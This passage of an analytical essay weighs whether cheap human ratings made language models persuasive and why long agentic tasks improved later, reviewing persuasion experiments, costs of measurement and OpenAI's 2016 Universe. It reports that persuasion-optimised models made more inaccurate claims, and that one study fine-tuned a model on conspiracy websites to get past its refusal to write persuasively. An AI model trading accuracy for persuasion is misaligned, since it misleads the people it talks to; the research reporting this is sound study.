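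With this method, two open Llama 3.1 models moved opinions 2.3 points further than their starting effect of 7.3 points. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9, which Hackenburg and colleagues describe as at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect on persuasion.

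| Comparison | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, with and without the reward model | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Open models, with and without imitation of persuasive conversations | +0.3 points, not significant | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 and of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

For models that OpenAI and xAI had already trained for their own products, the reward model added only 0.6 points to an average effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar to give the reward model much to choose between. Commercial training on ratings might have caused that similarity by making most replies persuasive, but the experiment can't confirm this.

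The two versions of GPT-4o come closest to a test of ordinary commercial training. They are thought to be the same size and differ only in their later training, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. On the study's fitted line, a model would need about 160 times as much pretraining to gain that much. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed between the versions, so human ratings are only one possible cause. The newer version came out a month before the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew, so the thumbs-up reward added in that update can't explain the difference.

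Accuracy usually fell when persuasion rose. Hackenburg and colleagues had one language model extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and another check them on the web, with results close to those of professional fact-checkers. Models were more persuasive when told to argue with facts and evidence than when told to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, opinions moved 15.9 points on average, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

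When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the false claims themselves probably didn't persuade people. They seem to be a by-product of putting more claims into a conversation. A listener who doesn't check facts has no reason to penalise them, and Wen and colleagues found the same weakness in hurried raters.

The extra claims explain only part of the reward model's effect, though. It added 1.15 claims per conversation, and across the different instructions each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so the added claims account for roughly 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The rest must come from other features of the replies, such as which claims the model chose or how it answered objections.

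### What it costs to measure a changed mind

These results support the idea that training on people's reactions can make a model more persuasive. But the reward model learned from changes in opinion, while raters in ordinary RLHF only say which reply they prefer, and the two signals cost very different amounts to collect.

At $20 an hour, a nine-minute conversation costs $3 in participants' time, compared with about $0.60 for choosing between two short summaries. The 56,283 conversations cost about $169,000, not counting the time spent on questions and written explanations. The cost is higher if the persuader is also a person. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes an experiment in which human persuaders earned a bonus of $1 for every 20 points they moved their partner, up to $5.

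A single change of opinion is also a noisy measurement, because people change their minds for reasons unrelated to the model's skill. The published results imply that opinions after the conversation vary by about 15 points from person to person, even after adjusting for where each person started. A researcher would therefore need about 700 people per version, at a total cost of roughly $4,000, to detect a 2.3-point difference between two versions of a model. If raters instead compared replies and preferred one version's 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons, costing $120 in total, would be enough to detect that preference.

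Training on machine-written scenarios is one way to cut the cost. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter persuader on 1,800 generated scenarios, with four attempts at each. Each conversation lasted at most six turns and ended at the third rejection. The method supplements the reward for the final outcome with rewards for intermediate steps, based on the listener's beliefs. Training a persuader this way has much in common with training a model to repair software, since both use groups of complete attempts and have to divide credit among the steps.

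Unlike approval, persuasion was never cheap to measure. The claim about price therefore holds only if replies that raters approve of also tend to change minds. Approval and persuasion probably overlap, because raters and listeners both respond well to a confident reply full of plausible facts. Hackenburg and colleagues could have measured the overlap directly by training a second reward model on plain preferences, but they didn't.

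### Persuasion without ratings

The same study includes models with no training on human preferences. The researchers took ten pretrained models, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, and trained each only to imitate 100,000 ordinary dialogues from UltraChat, a public collection. The dialogues weren't chosen for persuasiveness. Every model received the same later training, so differences between them came mainly from pretraining.

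These models still changed people's minds. Versions of the two Llama models trained this way had a starting effect of 7.3 points, about three quarters of the average for the commercial models. Persuasion also increased by 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That compute grew about 5,000-fold from the smallest model to the largest, which corresponds to nearly 7 points, or three times what the reward model added.

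*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a language model as the listener. Larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o persuaded it more than smaller ones did. That evidence is weaker, because a model's stated opinion may not change the way a person's does.

This is a serious problem for a strong version of the claim, because cheap ratings can't be the main reason a model can argue if it can get most of its persuasive ability from pretraining and imitation. Barnes's point that there are proficient humans to imitate fits these results better than the point that feedback is plentiful.

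The test doesn't completely rule out the influence of human ratings, however. A version of ChatGPT wrote the UltraChat dialogues, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human ratings, so the open models may have learned some of the raters' preferences indirectly. Their pretraining data may also have included a little chatbot output, since web text collected after 2022 contains some. Neither route easily explains why persuasion increased so steadily with scale, since all ten models imitated the same kind of dialogue, although larger models may be better at imitating ChatGPT.

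Lodoen and Orchard propose another way RLHF could make a model more persuasive. They argue that it makes the model's text sound human while hiding the people whose judgements shaped it, so readers take the text as neutral. If so, ratings could increase people's trust in chatbots without improving the chatbots' arguments. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure what readers believe.

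A more recent experiment compared stages of training directly. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, randomly assigned 835 people in the US to one of five sources of text. Participants read a text on each of ten political questions for at least 45 seconds and stated their agreement before and after. Three of the sources were successive versions of one model with 8 billion parameters:

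1. The researchers first trained it on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively.
2. They then had it imitate arguments from a collection published by Anthropic.
3. Finally, they trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim, in which one had moved readers more than the other.

| Source of the text | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
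| After conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| After imitating persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| After training on pairs | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Imitation helped and training on pairs added almost nothing, which is the reverse of what Hackenburg and colleagues found. But the margin of error on the last step is about 0.05, so the pairs could have added up to three quarters as much as imitation did. The pairs also came from the same collection as the arguments the model had just imitated, so they may have contained little new. Imitation may have looked better than it was, because the conspiracy websites could have damaged the model's ability to argue and the second stage may have repaired it.

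The GPT-4 result is another reason for caution. GPT-4 received a persuasive instruction and personal details about each reader, but its texts had no more effect than neutral ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points. Dalmiere and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information, had a 64.4% success rate against human persuaders. Their own study may have been poor at detecting persuasion, at least by GPT-4. They also didn't preregister it.

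It also does not compare models from before and after preference training. It started from a modified version of Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences. So neither study measures how much the same pretrained model moves opinions before and after ordinary RLHF, which is the comparison that matters most for the claim.

On this evidence, training on reactions can make an already persuasive model a few points more persuasive. The claim is more plausible for the style of a model's replies than for its basic ability to make a case, because there is better evidence that ratings affect length, confidence and agreement.

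### When long tasks improved

The timing at first seems to support the claim. OpenAI published its InstructGPT work in 2022, when comparisons of short replies were already practical. Public collections of cheap repository tasks began to appear in December 2024. Pan and colleagues' starting model solved 7.0% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% in 2026.

Progress was also fastest in mathematics and programming, where scores were easiest to get. Alibaba's Qwen-CUA agent, by contrast, still failed most of the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 in 2026. The large gain that Pu and colleagues got on AppWorld in controlled training runs shows, as dates alone can't, that access to scored tasks improves an agent.

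But pretraining, computing budgets and the length of text a model can read all grew over the same years. Subjects that are cheap to score also tend to be well represented in pretraining data. The web is full of programs and worked mathematics, while few people publish records of their clicks in a spreadsheet. A model would probably have learned programming before office work even if both had cost the same to score.

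Mathematics is the hardest case for the price explanation. Checking answers cost almost nothing in both 2022 and 2024, yet o1 appeared more than two years after InstructGPT, a delay that the price of building a grader can't explain.

Spending by the leading developers doesn't closely follow the price of tasks either. Anthropic reportedly discussed its billion-dollar budget for environments while good hand-built tasks were still expensive. Developers bought these tasks because they had come to expect a good return.

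In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he used coding agents every day and found them extremely impressive, but didn't think they could yet do the work of an employee or intern (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). The model scores above show how much software repair in particular has improved since then. Cheaper graders probably wouldn't fix some of the gaps Karpathy named, such as models' inability to remember what a user has told them.

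### Automatic scores in 2016

If expensive scores were the main obstacle, agents should have done well where somebody had already paid for the scores. OpenAI, a leading laboratory, believed in environments early and paid to build them years before ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) announced a platform on which a program could use a computer as a person does, with a screen, keyboard and mouse. It launched with a thousand environments, including games and browser tasks. In *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI, Clark (2016), who worked on the project, wrote that "AI's new strategic battleground is about environments and computation" and contrasted these with fixed datasets.

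Universe included 80 small browser tasks called Mini World of Bits, ranging from clicking a particular button to replying to someone in a simulated email program. The developers had also started work on more realistic tasks, such as finding a flight on a recorded copy of a booking site. For many games, a program read the score from the screen and passed it to the agent as a reward, so nobody had to judge the attempts.

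The agents started with no knowledge of language or of what a button was for. OpenAI described the usual method at the time as letting an agent "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials" until it happened on rewarded actions. This worked for Pong and, with some adjustments, for racing games, where random play soon earns a few points. On some browser tasks, the agents couldn't find the reward by trial and error but could learn by imitating people.

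Suppose two agents use the same environment and the same free grader. Their task is to reply to an email, which takes five correct clicks in order, and each screen has 20 places to click. One agent clicks at random and succeeds on average once in 3.2 million attempts. The other is a language model that picks the right place 60% of the time, and it succeeds about once in 13.

Karpathy, who worked on Universe's web agent, told Patel that the project had been "way too early" and that "your reward is too sparse and you just won't learn". Current computer-using agents start from a language model, which Karpathy thinks developers had to build first. On this account, earlier agents lacked pretraining, and cheaper scores became useful only after agents had it.

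One can reply that a weak starting model is itself what makes a score expensive. Suppose a task costs $B$ to build, the model makes $N$ attempts at it, each attempt costs $a$, and a share $p$ of them succeed. Then

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{B/N + a}{p}$$

If a task costs $2,000 and is attempted 320 times at $7.50 per attempt, each success costs $13,750 at a pass rate of 0.1% and about $690 at 2%. Making the task free would reduce either figure by only 45%, while raising the pass rate from 0.1% to 2% reduces the cost by 95%. Universe had made the task cost per attempt, $B/N$, tiny, but the pass rate, $p$, was close to zero on the harder tasks, so a success on them was still too expensive to obtain.

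This reply defends the claim by making it less informative. If the price of a signal includes all the failures before a success, then anything a model can't yet learn is expensive by definition, and the claim can hardly be wrong. The claim is more informative if "price" means what a developer pays for people, environments and graders. By that definition, Universe is strong evidence that price wasn't the only obstacle, and probably wasn't the first one.

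The reply is right, though, that comparisons, unlike long tasks, were useful even when models were weak. That difference alone could explain why training on comparisons came first, even if both signals had cost the same to set up.

Cheap comparisons of short replies may even have made long tasks less expensive to learn. RLHF made models better at following instructions, and an agent that understands a request to fix a bug is more likely to achieve a first success. No one has measured how large any saving was.

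### What developers could afford and what they sold

Developers could have paid for long tasks earlier. At $150 an hour, the manual work of setting up SWE-Gym would cost about $30,000, and the small rating contract Lambert gives as an example costs over 16 times as much. A laboratory that hired 40 contractors to rate replies for InstructGPT could presumably have hired a few programmers to prepare repositories instead.

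It is less clear what the money would have bought. The models of 2022 would have failed almost every repair. Most of the early gains from SWE-Gym also came from imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, and in 2022 there was no stronger model to imitate. Older models also couldn't read a long attempt in full, which no grader could have fixed, however cheap. Llama 2, from 2023, could take in about 4,000 tokens at once, while most attempts in Alibaba's coding data ran past 32,000.

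A sensible developer might therefore have put off buying long tasks until models improved. This is a weaker reason for delaying training on mathematics and short programming exercises, because a developer could have chosen problems the model could sometimes solve. Developers may have been slow to see how much this training could improve models, or may have had more pressing uses for their staff and computing.

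Chat was the most pressing use, since ChatGPT had made it OpenAI's main product. A company that sells short replies has good reason to collect judgements of them, whatever other training signals it could buy.

This explanation is compatible with the one based on price. Chat may have become the first product partly because developers could improve it cheaply, and thumbs-up buttons were cheap because the product already existed. Once developers could sell coding agents, they had a similar reason to pay for software tasks. That reason explains why spending on environments rose so sharply while good tasks were still expensive, which price alone does not.

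The explanations fit together best as a sequence. Pretraining gave models most of their ability to argue and, later, enough skill to succeed occasionally at long tasks. Developers used ratings first because they were usable from the start and suited the product. Ratings made replies more pleasing and perhaps somewhat more persuasive. Once models succeeded at long tasks often enough to learn from them, the price of environments and graders began to limit progress, and cheaper tasks helped. The price difference matters most in this last period and explains less about the earlier years, when agents failed even though free scores were available.

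### Experiments that could settle it

A researcher could separate the effect of expensive scores from the effect of a weak starting model by training a pretrained model from 2022 or 2023 on the cheap public tasks now available, choosing ones short enough to fit in its context window. If a lack of affordable tasks limited such models, this one should improve a great deal. If nearly all its attempts fail even on the easier tasks, cheap tasks would have made little difference at the time. Giving the same training to a current pretrained model of equal size would show how much the improvements in pretraining help. At the 6 cents per attempt estimated from Kang and colleagues' measurements, 100,000 attempts with each model would cost about $12,000 in total.

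The missing experiment on persuasion would start with a model pretrained only on text from before chatbots became common. One copy would imitate dialogues written by people. A second would do the same and then go through ordinary RLHF, with raters choosing between replies on everyday subjects. A third would train on measured changes of opinion. Each copy would try to persuade about 700 people, with a control group of similar size. If the second copy moved opinions much further than the first, cheap ratings do produce persuasion. If only the third did, winning approval and persuading people are separate skills, and the claim fails at its third step.

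Comparing pairs of subjects could separate the effect of a score's price from the effect of how much text was available in pretraining. For example, a developer could translate one set of programming tasks and tests into a common language and a rare one, so that a score costs the same in each. If price explains differences in skill, a model given equal training in the two languages should end up about equally good at both. A large and lasting gap would suggest that the amount of pretraining text was responsible.

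The role of the product is harder to test by experiment because it concerns what companies decided to buy, but their budgets would help. If spending on long tasks rose soon after prices fell, price was probably holding developers back. If it rose first at companies that had begun to sell agents, while prices were still high, demand for the product was the stronger cause. The most useful records would be from 2022 to 2024 and would show whether anyone at these companies proposed buying long tasks and why the companies turned the proposal down.
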